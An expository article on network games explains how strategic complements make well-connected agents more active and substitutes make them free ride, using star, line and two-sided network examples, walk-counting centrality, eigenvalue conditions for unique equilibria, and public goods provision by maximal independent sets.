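# Strategic complements and substitutes in network games: why well-connected agents do more in one and free ride in the other

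## Networks, best replies and the two kinds of strategic interaction

Economists use network games to study settings in which agents, such as people or firms, each decide how much of an activity to do, and each agent's payoff depends partly on what its neighbours in the network decide. The activity might be studying, research, petty crime or the upkeep of a front garden. In their survey *Games on Networks*, Jackson and Zenou (2012) describe much of the theory as concerning two classes of game. When a neighbour does more, an agent's incentive to do more rises in games of strategic complements and falls in games of strategic substitutes. Agents with many neighbours have more of this influence to respond to, so one would expect them to behave differently from agents with few, and the difference to run in opposite directions in the two classes.

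### Agents, links and the star

A network consists of a set of agents and the links between pairs of them. Two linked agents are neighbours. Networks are usually represented by a matrix G, whose entry g_ij equals 1 if agents i and j are linked and 0 if they are not. No agent is linked to itself. An agent's degree is its number of neighbours, which equals the sum of its row in G. Degree is a simple measure of position that counts only direct links, while finer measures such as Katz–Bonacich centrality also count longer walks starting from the agent.

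In a star, one agent, the centre, is linked to all the others, called spokes, and the spokes are not linked to each other. With four spokes and the centre listed first, the top row of the matrix is 0 1 1 1 1 and each of the other four rows is 1 0 0 0 0. The centre has degree 4 and every spoke has degree 1, the largest gap possible in a connected network of five agents.

Only an agent's neighbours directly affect its payoff. One spoke's action therefore does not directly affect another spoke, but it may change what the centre does, and the centre's action affects all four spokes. This indirect influence is why how much an agent does can depend on the whole network, not just on its own links.

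An agent's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions, one for each agent, in which each action is a best reply to the others. In the basic version of these games, the agents know the network and choose simultaneously. Some games have one equilibrium and others have many.

### Increasing and decreasing differences

The formal definition of the two classes compares gains. Take a low action x and a higher action x′ for agent i, and write y and y′ for two sets of neighbours' actions, with y′ the higher. The game has strategic complements if

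π_i(x′, y′) − π_i(x, y′) ≥ π_i(x′, y) − π_i(x, y),

where π_i is agent i's payoff. Each side is the gain from moving up from x to x′, and the gain is at least as large when the neighbours are doing more. Mathematicians call this property increasing differences. Reverse the inequality and the property is decreasing differences, which defines strategic substitutes.

*Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) gives an example of complements with two actions, joining or staying out. Joining costs c and brings a benefit α for every neighbour who joins. If α is 2 and c is 5, an agent loses 1 by joining when two neighbours have joined and gains 1 when three have, so each additional neighbour who joins raises the payoff from joining by 2. For substitutes, Jackson and Zenou suggest a book that neighbours can easily lend one another. Suppose access to the book is worth 1 and buying it costs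 0.4. An agent then gains 0.6 by buying if no neighbour owns a copy, but loses 0.4 if a neighbour already does.

Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, state a quicker test for when actions vary continuously and payoffs are smooth. The test is to differentiate the agent's payoff once with respect to its own action and once with respect to a neighbour's. Differences are increasing if this second derivative is never negative and decreasing if it is never positive.

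The same property determines the slope of an agent's best reply when it is plotted against the neighbours' actions. The line rises under complements and falls under substitutes. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, give the slope as −V₁₂/V₁₁, where V₁₂ is the second derivative just described and V₁₁ is the rate at which the marginal payoff from the agent's own action changes as the agent does more. At a best reply the marginal payoff is zero. If the neighbours do a little more, the marginal payoff changes by V₁₂ per unit of their increase, and the agent adjusts its own action until the marginal payoff is zero again. Since V₁₁ is negative, the slope has the same sign as V₁₂.

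### Price, quantity and the origin of the terms

Both terms come from the economics of oligopoly, the study of markets with only a few sellers. In *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer considered firms that compete in more than one market. A firm's move in the first market can change its marginal cost in the second, which changes how its rivals behave there. Whether this helps the firm depends on how more aggressive play, meaning a lower price or a higher output, affects the rivals' marginal profit. The firms' products are strategic complements if aggression by one firm makes aggression more profitable for the others, and strategic substitutes if it makes aggression less profitable for them.

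Two examples show the difference. Suppose a firm charging p sells 1 − p + ½q units when its rival charges q, and production costs nothing. Its most profitable price is ½ + ¼q, so when the rival raises its price by 1, the firm raises its own by ¼. Suppose instead that the two firms choose how much to produce, and the market price is 1 minus their combined output. A firm's most profitable output is then ½ minus half of its rival's, so it produces less when its rival produces more.

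Whether actions are strategic complements or substitutes depends on the payoffs and cannot be inferred from the kind of action. Bulow and colleagues showed that prices can be either, and so can quantities. Quantities can be complements, for instance, when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a one per cent rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage. The strength of the effect also varies between firms in a single industry. Vives and Vravosinos cite evidence from Belgian manufacturing that large firms' prices respond strongly to their competitors' prices, while small firms' prices show no such response.

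### One best reply for both cases

Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, showed that a large number of network games lead to the same best reply, a straight line with a floor at zero. When the agents differ only in their position in the network, one can choose units so that it becomes

x_i = max(0, 1 − δ × the sum of neighbours' actions).

The 1 is what an agent would do without any neighbours. The floor is zero because nobody can study for a negative number of hours. The spillover parameter, δ, measures how much one unit of a neighbour's action changes the agent's best reply. If δ is 0.25, the agent does a quarter of a unit less for each unit a neighbour adds, until it reaches zero, so the actions are substitutes. If δ is −0.25, the agent does a quarter of a unit more for each unit, so the actions are complements. At δ = 0 the agents ignore one another, and at δ =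 1 each unit a neighbour adds replaces one of the agent's own.

Sign conventions vary across the literature. *Network Effects in Markets and Games* (Wolitzky 2022), a set of MIT lecture slides, starts with the minus sign used above and switches to a plus sign for complements near the end.

At least two quite different payoffs produce this best reply. The first is quadratic:

π_i = x_i − ½x_i² − δ × x_i × (sum of neighbours' actions).

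Setting the marginal payoff to zero gives x_i = 1 − δ × the sum. The second payoff is a benefit minus a cost:

π_i = b(x_i + δ × sum of neighbours' actions) − κx_i,

where the benefit b rises at a diminishing rate, κ is the cost of one unit, and the units are such that an agent on its own stops at 1. With neighbours, the agent stops when its own action plus δ times theirs comes to 1, which is the same rule. Wolitzky's illustration is a small town where δ = 1 and residents tend their gardens. Each is willing to work until the niceness of their own garden and their neighbours' gardens adds up to 1, and beyond that point a still prettier street is not worth the effort.

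Both payoffs use the sum of the neighbours' actions, so if all neighbours do the same amount, the effect on an agent with four neighbours is four times the effect on an agent with one. Galeotti and colleagues point out that some games depend on the neighbours' average action instead. In those games, an additional neighbour who acts like the others changes nothing.

### Incentives and externalities

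The effect of a neighbour's action on an agent's incentive is distinct from its effect on the agent's payoff. Economists call an effect on the payoff an externality. It is positive if the agent benefits when a neighbour does more and negative if the agent suffers, however the agent responds.

Whether agents gain or lose from others' actions is independent of whether those actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Suppose each agent's payoff in a network game also included three times the sum of the other agents' actions. No agent can change this bonus by its own choice, so best replies and equilibria would stay the same, although each agent would gain more from others' activity. Subtracting the same amount would also leave behaviour unchanged. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2019) includes such terms separately in the payoff and calls them pure externalities.

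The two payoffs above share a best reply but have opposite externalities. Under the quadratic payoff, an extra unit from a neighbour changes an active agent's payoff by −δx_i, which is a loss when δ is positive. Under the benefit-and-cost payoff, it is a gain when δ is positive. Since δ can take either sign in both payoffs, they cover all four combinations of complements or substitutes with positive or negative externalities.

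| | Positive externality | Negative externality |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic complements (δ < 0)** | Joint effort: a research partner's work makes one's own work more productive | Status race: neighbours' showy spending lowers one's standing, and one spends more to keep up |
| **Strategic substitutes (δ > 0)** | Local public good: a neighbour's garden brightens the street, and one gardens less | Output competition: a rival's output pushes down the price, and one produces less |

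Joint effort and output competition come from the quadratic payoff, and the other two come from the benefit-and-cost payoff. In the status race, an agent's benefit depends on its own spending minus a fraction of its neighbours' spending.

Laboratory evidence supports the claim that people in a status race spend more when their peers do. Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, had participants earn money at a task and then spend as much of it as they liked on digital decals, whose only value was that their peers could see them. A participant's spending on decals rose about one for one with the average spending of their peers. The harm to peers is harder to observe, and it is an assumption in most of the seven models that Freer and colleagues compared with the data. In the simplest model, status equals one's own spending minus a multiple of the peers'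 average, so a peer's purchase lowers one's status but doesn't change the gain from buying a decal oneself, which makes it a negative externality with no strategic effect.

Concern for status can produce either complements or substitutes. Deroïan and Belhaj (2025), in *The Dark Side of Peers*, describe complementarity as the usual result in the literature on status games, where people work harder and are worse off than if nobody compared themselves with others. They then add people who lose heart when they fall too far behind. These people cut their effort when their neighbours work hard, and the game becomes one of substitutes.

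### Free riding, and doing too little without it

Free riding means doing less, or nothing, because neighbours already provide the benefit. It requires a positive externality, so that neighbours' actions provide a benefit, and strategic substitutes, so that the benefit is a reason to do less. Only the local public good meets both conditions. A firm also cuts its output when a rival expands, but the expansion harms the firm by taking some of its market. A researcher benefits from a partner's hard work, but responds by working harder.

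Joint effort can be underprovided even when each agent does more than it would alone. An example is a pair of linked agents with the quadratic payoff and δ = −¼. Each would do 1 alone. When they are linked, each does 1 plus a quarter of what the other does, so in equilibrium both do 4/3 and get a payoff of 8/9. If both did 2, each would get 1. Neither will go to 2 alone, because the agent who does so bears the whole cost of the extra effort while part of the gain goes to the partner.

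If the same pair has the benefit-and-cost payoff with δ = ¼, each does 4/5 in equilibrium. A quarter of the neighbour's 4/5 brings each agent's total to 1, the level it would have reached alone, at four fifths of the cost. Both would again gain if both did somewhat more, and here they are free riding.

Cooper and John proved a general version for identical agents who all affect one another. With positive externalities, everyone would prefer some common action above the equilibrium level, and with negative externalities, one below it. Both results hold whether the actions are complements or substitutes. When a game has several equilibria in which all agents act alike, the agents prefer the one with the highest action if externalities are positive. In a status race, however, the equilibrium with the highest actions can be the most inefficient, as Immorlica, Kranton and colleagues (2017) found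 in *Social Status in Networks*.

### The question for the star

We need only the best replies, not the externality, to predict who does what. Suppose that all five agents in the star start at 1, the amount each would choose alone, and then reconsider. The centre responds to a total of 4 from its neighbours, while each spoke responds to 1 from the centre. If δ is 0.2, the best reply is 0.2 for the centre and 0.8 for a spoke. If δ is −0.2, it is 1.8 for the centre and 1.2 for a spoke.

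At the first step, the centre falls below the spokes under substitutes and rises above them under complements, but these levels are not an equilibrium. Under substitutes, each spoke's best reply to a centre at 0.2 is more than 0.8, and the centre's best reply to spokes at 0.8 is more than 0.2. Under complements, each increase leads to further increases, and it is not obvious that the process stops. With a larger δ, the first-step pattern under substitutes might also reverse, with a busy centre supplying four idle spokes. It remains to determine whether the centre does more or less than the spokes in equilibrium.

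## Small spillovers: why the centre does more or less

In the star with four spokes, two equations determine the equilibrium. Let c be the centre's action and s the action of each spoke. As long as everyone does something, the floor at zero plays no part and the best replies are

c = 1 − 4δs and s = 1 − δc.

Substituting one into the other gives

c = (1 − 4δ) / (1 − 4δ²) and s = (1 − δ) / (1 − 4δ²).

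At δ = −0.2, the centre does 2.14 and each spoke does 1.43. At δ = 0.2, the centre does 0.24 and each spoke does 0.95. Reactions after the first step change these amounts but not whether the centre does more than a spoke. The two denominators are equal, so that depends on the numerators, which contain 4δ for the centre because it has four links and δ for a spoke because it has one.

The centre's action reaches zero at δ = 0.25 and stays there for any larger δ. Each spoke then has an idle neighbour and does 1, and the four spokes together give the centre at least as much as it would have provided for itself. An active centre with idle spokes is not an equilibrium for any δ below 1, because under substitutes the centre never does more than 1, so a spoke gets at most δ from it and makes up the difference. *Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2014) solves the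 star for any number of agents n. The centre stops at δ = 1/(n − 1), so with a hundred spokes a spillover of one per cent is enough. There is only one equilibrium until δ reaches 1, where a second one appears with the roles reversed.

### The equilibrium as rounds of reactions

Larger networks need matrix notation. Write x for the column of all actions and **1** for a column of ones. The product Gx lists the sum of neighbours' actions for each agent, so with nobody at the floor the best replies are x = **1** − δGx. Collecting the terms in x gives

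x = (I + δG)⁻¹**1**,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When δ is small, the inverse expands in the same way as the fraction 1/(1 + r) = 1 − r + r² − …, and the result is

x = **1** − δG**1** + δ²G²**1** − δ³G³**1** + …

Each term is one round of reactions. Suppose all agents start at 1 and repeatedly revise their actions at the same time. G**1** is the list of degrees, so in the first round each agent changes its action by −δ times its number of neighbours. In the second round it responds to its neighbours' changes, which were −δ times their own degrees, so it adds δ² times the sum of those degrees. The third round responds to the second, and so on.

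Under complements δ is negative, so −δ, δ² and −δ³ are all positive and every round adds to the earlier ones. Under substitutes the signs alternate. Agents cut back in the first round, partly reverse the cut in the second because their neighbours have cut back too, and then cut again by a smaller amount.

| Star with four spokes | Centre, δ = −0.2 | Spoke, δ = −0.2 | Centre, δ = 0.2 | Spoke, δ = 0.2 |
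|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After round 1 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| After round 2 | 1.96 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| After round 3 | 2.09 | 1.39 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| After round 4 | 2.11 | 1.42 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Equilibrium | 2.14 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

In the second round the centre and the spokes all add 0.16. The centre has four neighbours with one link each, and a spoke has one neighbour with four links, so the sum of neighbours' degrees is 4 for everyone. The centre and the spokes add equal amounts in every even round, so the whole difference between them comes from the odd rounds, where the sign of the additions depends on the sign of δ. The difference therefore has the same size in both games but the opposite sign, with the centre 0.71 above the spokes under complements and 0.71 below them under substitutes.

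In any network, the first round outweighs later rounds when δ is close enough to zero, so agents with more neighbours do more under complements and less under substitutes. How small δ must be depends on the network, and the first round does not rank agents with the same number of neighbours.

### Counting walks

The entries of G**1**, G²**1** and the later terms also count walks, which are routes along the links that may pass through the same agent more than once. A walk's length is the number of links it uses. A spoke has one walk of length one, to the centre, and four of length two, which go through the centre to each of the four spokes, including back to itself.

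Measures of social position based on such counts go back to Katz in 1953 and Bonacich in 1987. Katz–Bonacich centrality starts from 1 and adds a times the number of walks of length one from the agent, a² times the number of length two, and so on, where the weight a is small enough for the sum to be finite. If a equals the size of δ, this sum matches the series for complements term by term, so an agent's equilibrium action in the linear game with complements is its Katz–Bonacich centrality.

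Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, established this connection in a richer game. Each agent gains from its neighbours' effort but also competes with everyone, linked or not. Its best reply satisfies

βx_i = α − γX + λ × the sum of neighbours' actions,

where X is the total effort of all agents. The parameter α is the return to the first bit of effort, β measures how fast that return falls, γ is the strength of the competition and λ that of the complementarity between neighbours. Competition lowers every agent's incentive by the same amount, γX. It scales all actions down together and leaves their ratios alone, so actions remain proportional to Katz–Bonacich centrality with weight λ/β. The paper's best-known application is to the choice of which player to remove from a network, which is a separate matter from who does most.

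The theorem also covers a game of pure substitutes if the network is changed. This means treating every pair of agents as substitutes, then adding a complementarity between unlinked agents to cancel the substitution between them. Actions are then proportional to centrality in the network of missing links, with weight δ/(1 − δ). In the star, the missing links join every spoke to every other spoke, and the centre has none. At δ = 0.2 the weight is 0.25, which gives each spoke a centrality of 4 and the centre a centrality of 1. The equilibrium actions, 0.95 and 0.24, are in the same ratio. Bramoullé and colleagues point out that this version of the result applies to the star only while the centre is active.

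Alternatively, one can keep the original network and use a negative weight. Walks of odd length from an agent then lower its action, and walks of even length raise it. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) shows the same alternation in networks where links can be one-way and differ in strength.

Walks also show how a change in one agent spreads to agents who are not its neighbours. Suppose δ = 0.2 and one spoke in the star would now do 1.1 on its own instead of 1. In the new equilibrium, that spoke does about 0.105 more, the centre does 0.024 less and each of the other spokes does 0.005 more. With δ = −0.2, the changes are the same size, but the centre also does more.

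The directions are this clear under substitutes because the star is two-sided, meaning that its agents fall into two groups with links only between the groups. All walks between two given agents therefore have even length, or all have odd length. In a triangle, an agent affects each neighbour directly and also through the third agent. Under substitutes, the direct effect lowers the neighbour's action while the indirect effect raises it. Bramoullé and Kranton note that two-sided networks are the only ones in which such effects never conflict.

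### The middle of a line

A line of five agents, each linked to the next, is a harder test than the star. The second, third and fourth agents all have two neighbours, but only the third is in the middle. Bramoullé and Kranton computed the equilibria for δ = −0.3 and δ = 0.3.

| Position in the line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, δ = −0.3 | 1.66 | 2.19 | 2.32 | 2.19 | 1.66 |
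| Substitutes, δ = 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

In a line of five agents, activity under complements rises steadily towards the middle. Under substitutes, the middle agent does less than the end agents but more than its two neighbours. The end agents do a lot because they have only one neighbour to rely on. The second and fourth agents can therefore do little, so the middle agent, who has only those two as neighbours, has to do more itself.

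The middle agent and the second agent both have two walks of length one and six of length three. The middle agent has four walks of length two, against three for the second agent, and twelve of length four, against nine. They differ only in walks of even length, which raise an agent's action whatever the sign of δ, so the middle agent does 0.12 more than its neighbours in both games. In the star, where only odd walks matter, the order of the agents' actions reverses completely between the two games.

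Whether central agents do less under substitutes therefore depends on what "central" means. If it means degree, the statement holds when the end agents are compared with the rest, but degree does not rank the three inner agents. If it means Katz–Bonacich centrality with a positive weight, the middle agent is the most central and the statement is false. The statement is true for the version Bramoullé and Kranton use, which has a negative weight and leaves out the initial 1, so that direct neighbours raise an agent's centrality, neighbours' neighbours lower it, and so on. At δ = 0.3, this centrality is 0.55 for the end agents, 1.51 for the second and fourth agents and 1.10 for the middle agent. An agent's action is 1 minus δ times its centrality, so more central agents do less in every network in which all agents are active.

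The centrality measure is the equilibrium written in another way, so this is less of a finding than it may seem, but it still helps describe who gets to do little. In the working paper that preceded *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2011) observed that with a negative weight, an agent tends to be more central when its neighbours have few neighbours themselves. Those neighbours do more because they have few others to rely on.

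When δ rises to 0.5, the second and fourth agents stop, and from there until δ reaches 1 the only equilibrium is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The middle agent then does as much as it would without any neighbours.

### Complements without a ceiling

Under complements, the total settles only if the increases shrink from round to round. In the star, the increases change by a factor of 4δ² every two rounds. At δ = −0.4 they shrink towards zero, and the centre ends at 7.2 and each spoke at 3.9. At δ = −0.49 the centre ends at about 75 and each spoke at about 38. At δ = −0.5 the increases stop shrinking and there is no equilibrium.

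The general condition uses the eigenvalues of the network matrix. If each agent is assigned a number, and replacing every number with the sum of the neighbours' numbers multiplies them all by the same factor, that factor is an eigenvalue. In the star, if the centre has 2 and each spoke has 1, the sums are 4 for the centre and 2 for each spoke. These are twice the original numbers, so 2 is an eigenvalue, and it is the largest one. Under complements, after many rounds, the increases grow or shrink at a rate set by the size of δ times the largest eigenvalue. An equilibrium exists if this product is below 1. At 1 or above, each round of increases produces another at least as large.

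Complementarity can multiply activity several times well before that point. One of Bramoullé and Kranton's examples has two groups of four, with everyone linked inside each group and a single link between the groups. At δ = −0.25, the two agents who connect the groups each do 6.67 and the other six each do 5.33, although any of them would do 1 alone.

The formula still gives numbers beyond the threshold, but they are meaningless. For the star at δ = −0.6, it gives the centre an action of −7.7. In practice actions have a ceiling, since nobody can study for more than 24 hours a day, and with a ceiling an equilibrium exists for every δ. Suppose the ceiling in the star is 5. At δ = −0.6, the centre does 5 and each spoke does 4. At δ = −0.8, all five agents are at the ceiling, so the centre no longer does more than the spokes. Strong complementarity can therefore hide an effect of position that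 is visible when complementarity is weak.

### Substitutes and the lowest eigenvalue

With strategic substitutes, no agent does more than it would alone, so actions stay bounded, and an equilibrium always exists. Bramoullé and colleagues showed in 2014 that the game has a single equilibrium if the size of the lowest (most negative) eigenvalue is below 1/δ. If its size is above 1/δ, there may be several equilibria, and in every stable one at least one agent does nothing. An equilibrium is stable if play returns to it after a small disturbance, as agents gradually adjust towards their best replies.

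Their example is a network of six agents, three on each side, with each agent linked to all three on the other side. Suppose the agents on one side have the number 1 and those on the other have −1. Replacing each agent's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers multiplies every number by −3, which is the lowest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. The threshold is therefore δ = 1/3. Below it, each agent does 1/(1 + 3δ).

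At δ = 0.4, everyone doing 0.45 is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If the three agents on the left each do 0.01 more and the three on the right each do 0.01 less, an agent on the left gets 0.03 less from its neighbours, so its best reply rises by 0.4 × 0.03, or 0.012. The best reply on the right falls by 0.012. Both changes are larger than the original 0.01, so the gap keeps growing until the left does 1 and the right does nothing.

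Under substitutes, if a disturbance raises everyone's action at once, all agents then want to do less, and gradual adjustment takes them back to where they began. Only disturbances that push neighbours in opposite directions can grow, and the lowest eigenvalue measures the strongest reinforcement the network can give them.

Bramoullé and colleagues proved this with a potential function, which is a single function of everyone's actions. When one agent changes its action, the function changes by exactly as much as that agent's quadratic payoff, so each agent behaves as if it were maximising the same function. If δ times the size of the lowest eigenvalue is below 1, the function is a dome with one peak, which is the only equilibrium. Above the threshold there can be several peaks, and these are the stable equilibria. The result also holds for the benefit-and-cost payoff because it has the same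 best replies.

The six agents in the two-sided network occupy identical positions, so they have the same degree and the same centrality on any measure. Yet past the threshold three of them do everything, and position cannot explain which three. A large difference in behaviour therefore does not imply that agents differ in how well they are connected.

Rearranging the links can prevent the split. If each agent in one triangle is linked to its counterpart in another, there are again six agents, nine links and three neighbours each, but the lowest eigenvalue is −2 and the threshold is 1/2. At δ = 0.4 all six agents do 0.45, and this is stable. When one agent does more, its three neighbours want to cut back, but two of them are linked to each other, so each one's cut gives the other a reason to cut less.

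Bramoullé and colleagues apply the same comparison to research by firms. Eight firms form two local circles of four, and four more links are added so that every firm has three neighbours. If each firm gets a partner in the other locality, the network's lowest eigenvalue is −3. If half of the firms get a distant partner and half get another local one, it is about −2.24. For δ between 1/3 and about 0.45, only a few firms do research in the first network, while the second has stable outcomes in which research is spread more widely.

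The eigenvalue condition guarantees a single equilibrium but isn't necessary for one. The star's lowest eigenvalue is −2, which gives a threshold of 1/2, yet its equilibrium is unique up to δ = 1. Naghizadeh and Liu found that a necessary and sufficient condition is for the matrix I + δG, and every smaller matrix left after deleting some of the agents, to have a positive determinant. When links run both ways with equal strength, this is the same as the eigenvalue condition.

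Their theorem requires a single equilibrium whatever each agent would do alone, and the star, which appears to contradict them, fails that condition when δ = 0.6. If the centre would do 2 alone and each spoke would still do 1, there is one equilibrium in which the centre does 2 and the spokes do nothing, and another in which each spoke does 1 and the centre does nothing. The prediction that the centre stays idle at high δ thus relies on agents being alike in everything but position.

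### Who stops and who carries on

Once some agents have stopped, the formula still holds for the rest if one applies it to the network without the idle agents. One must also check that each idle agent gets enough from its active neighbours to stay idle. Ignoring the floor at zero gives wrong answers even in the star, where at δ = 0.3 the formula for the whole network puts the centre at −0.31 and each spoke at 1.09. Bramoullé and colleagues warn that common methods of estimating peer effects ignore this floor.

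In a line of four agents, everyone is active in the stable equilibrium until δ reaches about 0.618. At δ = 0.7 there are two stable equilibria, which are mirror images. In one of them, the first agent does 1, the second does nothing, and the third and fourth do 0.59 each. The second and third agents behave differently even though their positions in the line are equivalent. The third does as much as the fourth, who has half as many neighbours.

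The order of activity can even reverse. Suppose a network has two sides, one with four agents and the other with two, and each agent is linked to everyone on the opposite side. The two agents are then the well-connected ones, with four neighbours each instead of two. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) classifies the equilibria of all networks of this two-sided form, including the star. Its results imply that all six agents are active below δ = 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the two well-connected agents do nothing and the other four do 1 each. From 0.5 upwards, this is still an equilibrium, but there is also one in which the two well-connected agents do 1 each and the other four do nothing. The second equilibrium exists because two active neighbours are enough to make an agent inactive once δ is at least 0.5,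 which a single active centre cannot do in the star.

The number of equilibria can be large. In a 2011 paper by Bramoullé and colleagues, a randomly generated network of 20 agents had one equilibrium at δ = 0.15, three at δ = 0.35 and 31 at δ = 0.55. Only two of the three and seven of the 31 were stable, so chance can still play a large part in which equilibrium the agents reach.

Games that combine complements and substitutes can split in the same way. In a model of crime that Bramoullé and colleagues adapted from earlier work, friends' offences lower the cost of offending, while total crime reduces what each offender can gain. Six people form two separate triangles of friends, and in the initial equilibrium each commits 0.041 units of crime. The cost of crime then rises, which lowers the direct incentive to offend but makes friends' help more valuable. In the new stable equilibria, the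 members of one triangle commit slightly more crime than before, 0.042 each, and those of the other commit none, so total crime falls by almost half. The split occurs where the condition of Ballester and colleagues fails, so equally central agents no longer have to do equal amounts.

For δ between about 0.618 and 1, Misiak and Dziubiński proved that the active agents in any stable equilibrium form separate cliques. A clique is a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else, and a single agent counts as a clique. Each member of a clique of k agents does 1/(1 + (k − 1)δ). At δ = 0.7 that is 1 for an agent on its own, 0.59 for each member of a pair and 0.42 for each member of a trio. How much an active agent does depends only on the size of its clique, because its other links all lead to idle agents.

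### How long it takes to get there

An equilibrium prediction is of limited use if agents take very long to reach the equilibrium. Misiak and Dziubiński studied a process in which one randomly chosen agent at a time switches to its best reply. They measured time in rounds, in which each agent revises once on average. Near a stable equilibrium, the remaining distance shrinks each round by a fraction of roughly 1 − δ|λ|, where λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the active network. In the two-sided network of six, the distance shrinks by about 10 per cent per round at δ = 0.3 but only 1 per cent at δ = 0.33.

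However, the eigenvalues of the whole network do not reliably predict the speed of play. A star with four spokes has the same eigenvalues as a circle of four agents plus a fifth agent with no links. In simulations, play in the circle became very slow near δ = 0.5, while play in the star slowed only slightly, and at a different value of δ. Near δ = 0.5, the agents in the circle are about to split into active and idle ones. In the star, the centre is already idle by then, so the spokes have no active neighbour to react to.

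Play can also stay close to an outcome that is not an equilibrium for a long time. In the line of five with δ just below 1, the middle agent may stop early on, leaving a pair of active agents on each side. Each pair moves slowly towards 1/(1 + δ) per agent, and for most of that time the middle agent's two neighbours do enough between them to keep it idle. At δ = 0.99, they eventually provide only about 0.995 of the 1 that it wants, so it begins to act. Both pairs then break up, and play moves to 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle. Slow convergence of this kind occurred in about 21 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs. Anyone who stopped watching such a run before the reshuffle would conclude that the middle agent free rides, although in equilibrium it does the full amount.

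### What the quadratic payoff assumes

Economists usually derive the linear best reply from the quadratic payoff. In *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, Root and Sadler (2026) worked out the conditions an agent's preferences must satisfy for that payoff to describe its choices.

Neighbours' influences must be separate. If an increase in one neighbour's action can move an agent from a low action to a high one, it must never move the agent from high to low, whatever anyone else does. This condition fails if a colleague's work is useful when someone else supplies the data and redundant otherwise. Neighbours must also substitute for one another at a constant rate, so that one unit of one neighbour's action is always worth the same number of units of another's. This rules out settings in which only the most active neighbour counts.

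Two more conditions then yield the quadratic form. Best replies must be linear, and payoffs must satisfy what Root and Sadler call midpoint indifference, which concerns actions that are not best replies. At δ = 0.2, the centre's best reply is 0.2 when its neighbours do 4 in total and 0.6 when they do 2. When they do 3, halfway between, the centre must be indifferent between 0.2 and 0.6. The quadratic payoff meets this condition because overshooting the best reply lowers the payoff as much as falling short by the same amount. The benefit-and-cost payoff need not meet it. If the benefit is logarithmic, for example, the centre slightly prefers 0.6.

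Midpoint indifference does not affect the equilibria above, because every agent in them plays its exact best reply. It can matter when agents are limited to a few fixed levels, such as buying or not buying, and must take the better of two imperfect options.

Linearity is the more demanding assumption for the contrast between centre and spokes, because the series of rounds depends on it. If best replies are curved, the effect of an extra unit of a neighbour's activity varies with the level of activity, so counting walks with fixed weights no longer gives the equilibrium. Root and Sadler cite recent empirical work suggesting that estimates that assume linear responses can lead to significant policy errors when peer effects are non-linear.

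## Local public goods: who provides and who free rides

At δ = 1, a neighbour's unit is worth exactly as much as one's own, and the star has two equilibria. In one of them, the centre provides all of the good and the spokes provide none. *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) studies this case of perfect substitutes for goods that an agent pays for but cannot withhold from its neighbours. A farmer who tries a new fertiliser provides such a good, because neighbouring farmers can see how the crop turns out and need not run the trial themselves.

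### Filling the gap

Bramoullé and Kranton use the benefit-and-cost payoff with δ = 1:

π_i = b(x_i + sum of neighbours' provision) − c × x_i,

where c is the cost of one unit. The total at which b′ = c is the target, which equals 1 in the units used so far.

An agent whose neighbours provide S in total provides x_i = max(0, 1 − S), which is just enough to reach the target of 1, or nothing if the neighbours already meet it. Above zero, this best reply is linear in S however b is curved, because the cost per unit is constant and neighbours' units are perfect substitutes for the agent's own.

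In equilibrium, every agent thus has access to at least 1 unit, and those who provide anything have access to exactly 1. Many patterns of provision satisfy this. An equilibrium is specialised if each agent provides either 1 or nothing, distributed if everyone provides something, and hybrid otherwise. With two linked agents, any division of one unit between them is an equilibrium, specialised if one provides the whole unit and distributed if both contribute. A triangle with a fourth agent linked to one corner has a hybrid equilibrium, in which that corner provides nothing, the fourth agent provides 1, and the other two corners provide a half each.

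If all agents have the same number of neighbours, k, there is always a distributed equilibrium in which everyone provides 1/(k + 1). *Heterogeneity and Networks* (Goyal, 2018) shows that the star has no distributed equilibrium. If everyone were active, the centre and any one spoke would have to provide 1 between them, and so would the centre and all four spokes together. The other three spokes would then have to provide nothing, which is a contradiction. *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks* (Pandit and Kulkarni, 2016) extends this result to networks that contain an agent with a single neighbour, unless the two form an isolated pair. Either one of these two agents is idle, or both are active and the neighbour's other neighbours must all be idle, so somebody free rides in every equilibrium.

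### Providers as a maximal independent set

The specialised equilibria can be found from the network's links alone. Bramoullé and Kranton proved that a profile is a specialised equilibrium exactly when its providers form a maximal independent set. An independent set is a group of agents with no links among them, and it is maximal if every agent outside it is linked to someone inside.

To prove the first direction, suppose the members of a maximal independent set provide 1 each and everyone else provides nothing. A member gets nothing from its neighbours, so its best response is to provide the full 1. A non-member has at least one neighbour who provides 1, so its best response is to provide nothing. Conversely, two providers in a specialised equilibrium cannot be neighbours, since each would already get 1 from the other and would stop providing. An agent who provides nothing must have a neighbour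 who provides, since otherwise it would provide 1 itself. The providers therefore form a maximal independent set.

Every network has at least one such set. Goyal builds one by going through the agents in any order and including each one unless it is a neighbour of an agent already included. In the star, starting with the centre gives a set containing only the centre, while starting with a spoke excludes the centre and includes all four spokes. These two sets give the star's two specialised equilibria.

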